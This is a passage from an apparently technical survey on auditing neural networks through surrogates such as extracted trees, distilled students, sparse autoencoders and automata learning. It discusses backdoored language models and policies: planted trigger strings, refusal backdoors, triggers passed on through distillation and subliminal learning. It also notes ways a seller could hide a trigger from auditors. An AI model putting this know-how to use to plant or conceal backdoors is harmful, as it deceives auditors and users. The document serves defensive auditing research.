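Usman and colleagues fitted the tree to a quarter of the triggered images set aside for that purpose. The resulting rules detected 86% of new triggered images for handwritten digits, 83% for CIFAR-10 and 95% for German traffic signs. When they fitted the tree to only 1% of the set-aside images, detection fell to 54%, 76% and 92%. In both cases, the rules wrongly matched at most 2% of clean images.

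So few examples were probably enough because the rules read the last hidden layer, where the network has already combined the white square's pixels into a few strong signals. A tree that reads pixels would have to recognize the square by testing them one at a time. But rules about hidden units don't show where the square is in the image. To find it, the researchers compared heat maps of the pixels that influenced correct and incorrect answers. Blanking out the pixels they identified restored the correct answer for 94% of triggered traffic signs. For a different trigger, which gave the whole image the look of a sunset, the rules still detected 88% of triggered images, but blanking out pixels corrected fewer than 5%.

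Even the smallest sample contained many triggered inputs by the standards of the loan network. For handwritten digits, it had 50 triggered images and 5,000 clean ones, so about 1% were triggered. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the sample contains no triggered input.

### Control policies

For networks that control something step by step, the closest evidence comes from a fault that nobody planted. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that a network can learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a trained network that easily beat its opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

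Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned such networks into short Python programs made of nested if-statements. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position, and the program did worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. When they replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, the program no longer had this weakness and played the original game as well as before. They could find the shortcut in the program because the network used it throughout ordinary play and because they already knew what to look for.

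Searches of the preprint literature found no test of tree or program extraction on a control policy with a planted trigger. Work on backdoored policies tends to examine activations instead. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), for instance, compares how strongly a policy's 256 neurons respond to the trigger and to the goal, then uses the difference to flag episodes that contain the trigger. A researcher could run VIPER on the same kind of policy, but would have to choose how often the trigger appears during play, which would largely determine whether the extracted tree includes the trigger.

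## Do triggers survive when one network is distilled into another?

Researchers have rarely tested whether planted triggers survive in extracted trees and rule lists, but they have often tested whether triggers survive distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and costs less to run. Like an extracted tree, the student is in effect a surrogate for the original network, but nobody can read it. It can also hold far more exceptions than a 15-question tree, so if it loses a trigger, limited size is probably not the reason.

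### Text and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from those probabilities. A student can learn from the sampled tokens or from the probabilities.

In text distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers. For each token t in an answer, training lowers

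−log S(t),

where S(t) is the probability that the student gives to t. In probability distillation, the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution T at each position, so training lowers

Σ_v T(v) log(T(v)/S(v)),

where v runs over the vocabulary. This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does.

A teacher's probabilities give a student more information than its written answers do. Suppose a backdoor has raised the chance that the teacher opens an ordinary answer with "Sorry" from 0.1% to 1%. Only about one in a hundred written answers will open that way, but a student trained on probabilities receives the 1% figure with all hundred. Tree extractors can also train on either answers or scores, but most fit the network's answers, such as "approve", and ignore the score behind each one.

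De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that backdoors with rare triggers usually do not transfer to student models distilled on clean data. Across six backdoored language models, the triggers worked on the students less than 6% of the time. However, an attacker who plans for distillation can design a trigger that survives it.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared distillation from a teacher's text with distillation from its probabilities, using the same prompts. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular string, such as "BadMagic" or "19152", then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary prompts without the string. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. For the three rare strings they tried, students that learned from text refused at most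 2.5%, no more than models that had not been trained on the teacher's outputs. Students that learned from probabilities refused between 6.5% and 46%, averaging 22%.

The trigger itself may not have transferred to those students. Mansurov and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger but didn't test other odd strings. The students may instead have become more likely to refuse any prompt containing something that looks out of place. Some of their answers fit this explanation. One student refused to write a database query because "BadMagic" is not a valid SQL keyword, and 14 of the 60 refusals from one group of students similarly gave the trigger as the reason. An auditor could easily mistake such an answer for sensible input checking.

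De Muri and colleagues also used probability distillation, but almost none of the triggered behavior transferred to the student. This may be because their triggers made models comply with harmful requests. Triggers that cause refusals may transfer more easily, since any modern chat model can already refuse and needs only a small change to do so more often.

### When the student sees the trigger

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, deliberately put the trigger into the distillation data and measured how the student responded to it. The trigger was the string "tq", and the planted behaviour was the answer "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They planted it in teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters from three model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), then distilled each teacher into a student of 0.5 or 1 billion parameters from the same family. Of the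 3,000 distillation prompts, 150 (5%) contained the trigger. "tq" appeared at a random point in the instruction in half of the runs and at the end in the other half. Each combination of model family and trigger position had three separately trained teachers, for a total of 18 teacher–student pairs.

A student that refuses when it sees "tq" may have learned that string, or it may refuse at any strange pair of letters. To tell these apart, Sumit and colleagues also inserted six control strings of the same length: zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq. They define a model's selectivity as

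S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6,

where A is the share of answers that begin with the planted refusal when the trigger is present, and C₁ to C₆ are the shares for the six controls. A model that refuses only on "tq" has a selectivity of 1, and a model that refuses on everything has a selectivity of 0.

They also trained students with no teacher at all. These students saw the same 3,000 prompts, with human-written answers to the clean ones and the planted refusal on the 150 triggered ones. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the refusal rate with the trigger and the second is the average rate with the controls:

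| Family and position of trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | 8% / 9% |
| Llama, random | 100% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 15% / 12% |
| Gemma, random | 100% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 31% / 21% |
| Qwen, at the end | 99% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 10% / 9% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 92% / 4% |
| Gemma, at the end | 100% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 88% / 11% |

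With a randomly placed trigger, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students lost the trigger. They refused on "tq" no more often than on the controls, and they also refused 12% of instructions with nothing added. The Gemma students kept the trigger, but their refusals on the wrong strings rose from 14% to 26%.

When the trigger came at the end of the instruction, the Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had hardly learned "tq" specifically, and refused on almost any two letters at the end of an instruction. A test that measured only how often "tq" caused a refusal would have scored those teachers at 99% without showing that other letter pairs worked too.

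At the end position, Llama students trained on the 150 examples alone, without a teacher, reached a selectivity of 0.89, compared with 0.91 after distillation. The three Llama teachers had selectivities from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all three of their students reached about 0.91, so the students evidently learned the boundary from the data. Gemma's students also did almost as well without a teacher.

Qwen's students did need a teacher, which helped mostly through the text of its answers. Students that trained on those answers without the teacher's probabilities refused on the trigger 62% of the time, compared with about 10% without a teacher. The triggered examples were the same in both cases, so the 2,850 clean answers must account for the difference. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits its own family's style much more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few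 triggered examples. They didn't test this, for instance by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

The students also learned the trigger's position from the data. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" only at the end refused 44%, 84% and 89% of instructions when it was in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of instructions with "tq" in the middle, but about 86% with it at the end. Testing only the middle position would have made the students look nearly free of the trigger.

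For Qwen, the students' refusal rate on the trigger jumped from 7% to 95% when the number of triggered prompts at the end position rose from 60 to 150. Going to 300 added only 3 points. Because the total stayed at 3,000, these runs don't show whether the number of triggered examples or their share of the data made the difference.

Without any triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family, even though these students trained on probabilities as well as text. This measure may miss triggered behavior that is worded differently, because Sumit and colleagues count only answers that begin with the exact planted sentence. When Mansurov and colleagues scored their own students by exact wording, every one got 0%, including students that a judge model rated as often refusing in other words.

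The study used only one trigger string and one refusal, and five per cent is far more than an auditor could expect to meet by accident. But it does show that "the trigger survived" can describe quite different student networks.

### Abilities that the teacher never shows

A network may also have abilities that don't appear in any of its answers. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing a dangerous ability (called unlearning), but a little more training often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether the ability would also come back in a student distilled from such a model.

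The first experiment tested the most favourable case for unlearning. One small language model trained on English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", trained on English only. The bilingual model then trained to match the oracle's probabilities in both languages until the two models gave nearly identical outputs. When both were then trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third network, trained from random weights to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

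Lee and colleagues then used three practical unlearning methods and distilled each suppressed model into a student with random starting weights. The students relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than their teachers in both domains, Korean and arithmetic. In some cases they were almost as slow as a model that had never trained on the ability. The weakest result came from a teacher that still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, so its answers still showed part of the ability.

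They could also set the amount of hidden ability that survived. They started some students from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random noise,

θ = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN,

where N is the noise, β its scale and α the share of the mixture that it makes up. The larger α was, the more slowly the student relearned. So the hidden ability reached a student mainly through the weights it started from.

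For an auditor, this is different from losing a trigger. A backdoor is part of the network's function because some input sets it off, so a surrogate that lacks it is wrong about that input. If no input brings out an ability, the ability is not part of the function, and even a surrogate that matched the network on every possible input would correctly leave it out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

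A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The transfer worked mainly when the teacher and the student came from the same base model.

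A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher has the same weights after a small change d. On any input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)d, where J(x) is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

η J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where η is the size of the step. The component of this move along d is proportional to |J(x)d|², which is never negative. Whatever x is about, then, imitating the teacher's outputs on it moves the student towards the teacher's weights or, at worst, not away from them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that Cloud and colleagues' own theory has this form.

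Blank and colleagues traced preferences such as a liking for owls to a single list of numbers that the teacher's instructions in effect add to its internal activations. The student learns to add a similar list, and undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. Earlier work summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that most of the transfer depends on rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a biased teacher than under a neutral one, and the five tokens with the largest differences in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the total difference.

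*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that distillation can also pass on a backdoor. Unlike a general liking for owls, which changes a model's activations on nearly every input, a backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary inputs alone. The researchers trained teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then distilled them into students on number sequences that contained neither names nor French. On average, the teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and the students on 23.5%. Neither answered in French on any other prompts.

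This required favourable conditions. The students shared the teachers' base model and learned from probabilities, and the researchers kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. When the students learned from text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17% before dropping to 8.5%. When the researchers tried to pass on a different skill, counting letters, to a student from another base model, that student did no better than one whose teacher had no special training.

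Tang and colleagues show that a shared base isn't strictly necessary, at least for animal preferences. In one family of small models, 97% of students trained on numbers from a teacher with the same base had a stronger preference than any control student. The median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of training data, 19% of students beat every control, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

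In probability distillation, sharing a base model with the teacher gave the student no consistent advantage. With this method, the student also receives the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even at positions where no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the training objective, transfer fell sharply between identical models and almost vanished from a small model to a larger one. So some of the apparently hidden transfer between different models comes from ordinary information in these probabilities.

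### What should carry over to trees and rules

A student distilled from the text of clean prompts doesn't acquire a rare trigger, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to trees. A tree fitted to a network's answers gets the same kind of evidence and has less capacity. It also has no equivalent of subliminal learning, because the calculation above requires a student whose weights start near the teacher's, and a tree has no weights. A tree grown on number sequences also couldn't test whether a prompt contains a woman's name, because none of its training inputs would contain one.

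Tree extractors have one advantage over the students in these experiments because they can choose their own inputs. Some Qwen teachers refused on almost any two-letter ending, so a sampler that inserts random strings into prompts would have caught them without trying "tq". Training can evidently leave a trigger much broader than the attacker intended. If the loan network's backdoor also fired when exactly one of its 16 values was wrong, about one application in 3,900 would set it off, 17 times as many as before.

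If the sample does contain the trigger, a tree is like the students without a teacher, because the examples alone determine where the boundary lies. When an extractor builds a branch around one sampled exception, it uses about seven questions instead of 16, which broadens the trigger.

Selectivity would be a useful measure for such trees, but it depends heavily on the choice of controls. A tree that has learned ten of the 16 conditions will have a selectivity of almost 1 if the controls are random patterns of 16 values, because only one in 1,024 will match those ten. Its selectivity will be 0 if each control keeps the ten values and changes one of the other six. Sumit and colleagues left near misses such as "TQ" for later work, so their figures may also overstate how precise some students are.

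I expect their numbers to apply less well to decision trees, because the jump between 60 and 150 examples comes from gradually adjusting a network's weights, and a tree learner chooses its splits differently.

Trees probably also wouldn't benefit from the teacher's clean answers as the Qwen students did, because that benefit seems to depend on how easily a network fits a familiar style.

Given the position result, a rule that ties a keyword to one place in a sentence, as some rules extracted from DistilBERT do, may describe only where the trigger appeared in the sample.

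Lee and colleagues' result applies to any black-box surrogate, because such a surrogate is built without using the network's weights. A bank can't use a decision tree fitted to the network's answers, however faithful, to find out whether further training could restore a suppressed behaviour. White-box extraction might help, since the traces of that behaviour are in the weights, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

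Whether a trigger survives is hardest to judge when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned one of three labels to each point in a set on a plane, trained a teacher to memorise the labels, and trained students on 60% of the points. Students trained only on the labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly chance, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50%. On an arithmetic task, some students recovered all of the teacher's memorised answers that were not in their own training data.

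The reason is clearest for a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Each exact probability gives one equation for the weights, so 41 independent examples are enough to find 41 unknown weights. A yes/no answer shows only whether the total is above or below zero. Solving for the weights recovers the whole function because the student has the same form as the teacher. A tree has a different form, so one that matches the network's probabilities on ordinary inputs may still differ from the network on other inputs.

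Still, a tree could benefit from the scores of ordinary applications if the trigger leaves a trace in them. Suppose that each matching value in the loan network's trigger moves the log-odds of approval by 0.1, too little to change a decision until all 16 match. A sample of 10,000 applications puts about 1,250 in each leaf of T. If nothing else moves the scores within a leaf, the average score of applications with a given trigger value will differ from that of the rest by about nine times the sampling error. A tree fitted to the log-odds would then split on inputs that T never uses, even if the sample contained no triggered application. A tree fitted to the answers would not detect the trigger. A seller who expects this test can train the network so that partial matches don't change its scores, or offer an interface that returns only "approve" or "refuse".

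## Does high fidelity carry over to small groups and unfamiliar inputs?

A surrogate can misdescribe a network even when nobody has planted a trigger in it. Researchers have measured such fidelity gaps both on inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate and on small groups within familiar data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate and defines the explanation's success relative to a chosen distribution of questions about the system.

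### Brackets in new arrangements

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early clear demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the trained networks, the first attention layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second seemed to find the most recent bracket at the same depth.

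An attention layer compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position. The lists had 32 numbers each in these networks. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- They sorted the lists from the same strings into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster.
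- They made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading it over several.

Researchers often use simplifications like these to interpret a network. Each one also produces a simplified network that can run on the same inputs as the original, so Friedman and colleagues could measure how often the two made the same prediction.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified network agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements the two often disagreed, and since the original still got nearly all of them right, anyone who judged it by the simplified version would have underestimated it.

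Putting all the attention on one position had the opposite effect. This simplified version matched the original on new structures and diverged only on strings with deeper nesting than in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on those strings and the simplified version did slightly better, so an auditor who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the original. In many of the original's errors, it gave the correct position the most attention but also attended too much to others, and the simplification removed that fault.

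The four-dimensional version probably failed because it didn't represent depth precisely. Friedman and colleagues found that their simplified lists recorded the parity of a bracket's depth (whether it was odd or even) more reliably than the depth itself. Parity may be enough for a short string with few candidates, but a long string can have brackets at several different odd depths, which parity can't distinguish.

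The paper's appendix makes the first result less alarming. The test strings with familiar structures were at most 30 symbols long, because longer strings hardly ever repeat a structure (16 pairs of brackets can form about 35 million). When the researchers drew fresh strings from the training distribution, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new structures. The near-perfect agreement therefore came from an unusually easy test set, and an ordinary random sample would have exposed the mismatch. A random sample would not have exposed the problem with deeper nesting, however, because the training distribution contains no strings nested that deeply.

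The researchers then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not visibly lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

The gap also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and keywords, which nearby text often determines, and larger for names that had already appeared in the same function. For those names, cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language. That head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. A single score averaged over all characters and heads would have hidden most of this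 effect.

Fitting the simplification to unfamiliar inputs as well might close some of these gaps. Friedman and colleagues caution that it may not be enough, because a feature can matter a great deal on unfamiliar inputs but account for little of the variation in a network's activations. They also simplified only one part of each network at a time. Extracting a whole program from a transformer replaces many parts at once, which could make the gaps larger.

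### Three rules behind the same answers

Sometimes more than one rule fits all the familiar inputs, so testing a network on them can't show which rule it has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of one type of bracket as valid or invalid. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A transformer could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking either whether the numbers were equal or whether the brackets were properly nested.

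All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest correctly. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, and the nesting rule rejects them all. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them.

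Another 18 networks followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets about half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Like a deliberately planted backdoor, this unplanned shortcut had no visible effect on ordinary test data.

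Suppose an auditor extracts the counting rule as a surrogate for one of these networks. The rule labels every familiar string correctly, so its fidelity on those strings is at least 99% for all 270 networks. On the new strings, its fidelity is 100% for the 66 networks that count and at most 10% for the 28 that mostly follow the nesting rule.

The auditor could easily find the difference here by changing how the test strings are drawn. If a coin toss decides each symbol in a string of 20, the string has equal numbers of both brackets 17.6% of the time, and ten out of eleven of those strings are wrongly nested, so the two rules would disagree on about 16% of random strings. Such strings were missing from the ordinary test data only because Li and colleagues had excluded them. The loan network's trigger is much harder to find because it is rare even among random applications.

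The networks' activations on familiar strings also helped predict how they would treat new strings, although their answers on the familiar strings did not. In some networks, an attention head separated positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which proper nesting forbids, from all others. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so the test missed them. A similar test worked on 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, though with more false alarms.

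This is encouraging for white-box audits, but Li and colleagues could check how hundreds of networks behaved on the new strings. An auditor with one purchased network would already need to know which internal pattern goes with which rule.

Removing a component to see what it does can also mislead. Forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed behaviour on the new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). In networks with one type of the telltale heads, the change even made the network follow the nesting rule more closely, so those heads worked against the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. If an auditor disables part of a network and sees no change on ordinary inputs, that part may still matter on others.

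Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test interpretations on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail. The wrongly ordered brackets test the nesting rule in this way.

### Stand-ins for parts of language models

Many published interpretations of language models describe a second, more readable network that stands in for part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that these interpretations can be trusted only as far as the second network is faithful to the part it replaces, and that researchers have barely tested whether the interpretations hold for inputs chosen to break them.

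Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of why these stand-ins fail on unfamiliar text. They study sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations at one layer, and transcoders, which reconstruct the output of an MLP from its input. Both produce an approximation

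ĥ = Wz + b,

where z lists how active each feature is (most are at zero), b is a constant and each column of W is the direction that one feature contributes. The columns together form a "dictionary". A dictionary trained on ordinary text covers the directions that the model uses most on such text. Other text can shift activity to directions that the dictionary covers poorly.

To measure the mismatch, they compare the r directions that matter most in the dictionary with the r directions that the model uses most on the new text. If Π_dict and Π_new are the projections onto these two sets, the gap is

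Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖.

The avoidable part of the projection loss from using the dictionary's directions provably lies between two multiples of Δ². Any mismatch therefore causes some avoidable loss, but the proof covers only projection loss, not every kind of faithfulness.

Their repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 activations from the unfamiliar text. They tried it on prompts that tend to provoke false statements. Replacing the original activations in GPT-2 small with a transcoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.0473 before the repair and 0.0014 after it. The improvement was much smaller for a larger model, Pythia-1.4B (from 0.0354 to 0.0276), and for a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.0652 to 0.0602).

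Rotation alone brought Δ to zero in GPT-2, but the top features' measured effect on the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so the geometric gap is evidently only part of the problem.

A poorly fitting dictionary can reverse an explanation. In one prompt, GPT-2 was about to produce the word "American". According to the original dictionary, three of the active features together pushed the model away from nationality words, with a score of −0.55. According to the repaired dictionary, the same features with the same activity pushed the unchanged model towards those words, with a score of +1.39.

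The repair needs examples of the unfamiliar text, so it can't help an auditor who has never seen a triggered input. Measuring Δ on a large sample of ordinary traffic wouldn't help either. The directions a model uses most come from a matrix M of averaged products of activations. If a share p of the traffic contains a trigger, the matrix becomes

(1 − p)M_ordinary + pM_triggered,

which differs from M_ordinary by only p(M_triggered − M_ordinary). With p = 2^−16, the dictionary would look almost perfectly aligned even if it failed completely on triggered inputs.

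### Small groups in familiar data

An overall fidelity score can also hide poor agreement on a group that makes up a noticeable part of the test data. If the overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share q of the test inputs, the fidelity within that group can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/q,

or zero if this is negative. With an overall fidelity of 95%, a group that makes up 10% of the inputs could have a fidelity of only 50%, and one that makes up 5% could have a fidelity of zero. The triggered applications to the loan network are an extreme example.

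Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how large such gaps are in practice. They trained networks on four data sets, fitted surrogates to them and compared fidelity between sexes or races. For small decision trees, the gaps in percentage points were:

| What the network predicts | Groups compared | Average gap between groups | Worst group's shortfall from overall fidelity |
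|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five races | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two races | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The paper's summary gives gaps of up to 7% between subgroups, which is consistent with the results for these trees. LIME, which fits a separate linear surrogate around each case, had much larger gaps on two of the data sets and similar or slightly smaller gaps on the other two. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the bar exam data, fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 points below average.

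The group with the lowest fidelity wasn't always the smallest, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the fidelity gap between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues evened out the numbers by repeating examples from smaller groups when they fitted the trees. This did little to reduce the gap for most data sets and widened it substantially in one case.

Other changes narrowed the gaps more. When the researchers used only ten intensive-care measurements that carried almost no information about a patient's sex, the gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. This suggests that surrogates treat groups differently partly because the other inputs reveal group membership. But gaps of up to 6.6 points remained when the researchers scored the trees on how well the trees ranked patients by risk. Training the bar exam network to treat races more equally reduced the trees' average gap from 7.4 points to 0.8,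 but made the network itself perform worse.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulated data to separate the possible causes. They applied LIME to neural networks and varied one property of the data at a time. The largest gap between the two groups was:

- 27.6 points when the same inputs led to different outcomes in the two groups;
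- 4.5 points when the training data left out part of one group's range;
- 1.6 points when one group had few training examples;
- 1.6 points when the network lacked a relevant input.

A difference in the underlying rule therefore mattered far more than a group's size. On real income data, which had such a difference, the networks' gaps were still 6.7 and 7.8 points after the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women. A backdoor also makes one set of inputs follow a different rule, so these results give some reason to expect poor fidelity there too. But LIME's linear surrogates represent exceptions poorly, and a tree with enough examples could give those inputs their own branch.

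Gaps like these matter when an auditor uses a surrogate to judge whether a network is fair. One common test compares approval rates between two groups. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let d be the average of S(x) − N(x) within a group. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

(surrogate's difference in approval rates) − (network's difference) = d₁ − d₀.

A surrogate can have the same fidelity for two groups and still misrepresent how the network treats them, if its errors favour one group. Suppose a network approves half of all men and half of all women, and a surrogate disagrees with it on 10% of each group. If the surrogate approves all the men in dispute and refuses all the women in dispute, its fidelity is 90% for both groups, but it approves 60% of men and 40% of women. An auditor would see discrimination that is absent from the network's decisions, and comparing the two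 groups' fidelity would not reveal the mistake.

A surrogate's errors can also make an unfair network look fair. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) warn in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that someone choosing among equally faithful surrogates can pick one that makes the network look fairer than it is, which can't be detected by measuring fidelity alone.

### Agreement with the network and with the truth

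A surrogate that is equally faithful for every group may still be inaccurate, since it can copy a useless network perfectly. Fidelity sets a minimum for the surrogate's accuracy only when combined with the network's accuracy. If the surrogate gives the network's answer 95% of the time and the network is right 90% of the time, the surrogate must be right at least 85% of the time.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can match a network closely but predict the true values much less accurately. The surrogates are linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, and R² measures agreement. On a medical insurance cost dataset, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, so a more accurate model of the same form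 was available.

Some loss is unsurprising, because the surrogate copies the network's errors and the directly trained model doesn't. But the loss is oddly large. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the test data, the difference between them (0.11) would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error is only 0.13 on the same scale. A well-trained network shouldn't leave so much easily corrected error, so the result may partly reflect how Eshbaugh trained or tested these models.

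In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of homes by local income, then also tested it and its surrogate on the top and bottom tenths, which were absent from training. In the bottom tenth, the surrogate's R² with the network fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network behaving much less linearly there. But R² divides the disagreement by the variance of the network's outputs, so the same disagreement would also give a lower R² if the network's predictions varied less among homes in poorer areas.

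The surrogate's agreement with the network was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth. But its typical error was 38% larger than the network's in the middle range and 9% smaller in the top tenth, where the network itself did badly. An auditor who checked the surrogate's predictions against real prices in the top tenth would think the network more accurate than it was, and could not detect the mistake from the fidelity score.

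## Can a search for disagreements find what sampling misses?

An auditor can search for a counterexample, an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree, instead of measuring fidelity on a fixed set of test inputs. Extraction then becomes a loop in which the auditor proposes a surrogate, searches for a counterexample, corrects the surrogate on that input, and repeats until the search finds nothing. Finding a rare exception no longer depends on chance, provided that something can guide the search towards it.

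### L* and its two questions

The classic version of this loop is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It builds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. L* relies on two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the network accepts one particular string. Running the network gives the answer.
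- An equivalence query asks whether the proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. If it doesn't, the answer has to include a counterexample.

Suppose a network accepts strings of brackets that balance. L* keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are continuations, and fills it in with membership queries. At first the only continuation is the empty one:

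| Beginning | Nothing added | ")" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| ( | reject | accept |
| ) | reject | reject |
| (( | reject | reject |
| | accept | reject |

With the first column alone, "(" and ")" look identical, so L* gives them the same state. The two-state automaton wrongly accepts "))", because a closing bracket leads from that shared state back to acceptance. Once an equivalence query returns "))" as a counterexample, L* adds the second column, which distinguishes "(" from ")". The table now has three different rows, so the next automaton has three states: balanced, one bracket open, and impossible to balance. It handles brackets nested one deep but fails on "(())", which is the next counterexample.

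An automaton needs separate states for two input prefixes exactly when some continuation, added to both, leads to different answers. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that the L* algorithm uses this fact to find the smallest correct automaton, in time polynomial in the automaton's number of states and the total length of the counterexamples. The guarantee requires that a finite automaton can describe the network, and that every equivalence query, which checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all inputs, gets a correct answer.

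Nobody can answer an equivalence query by running the network, because there are infinitely many strings to try. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that random tests can replace these queries, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic, like the one Ozaki and colleagues obtained for trees, so the tests can still miss a rare trigger.

### Looking for conflicts in the hidden states

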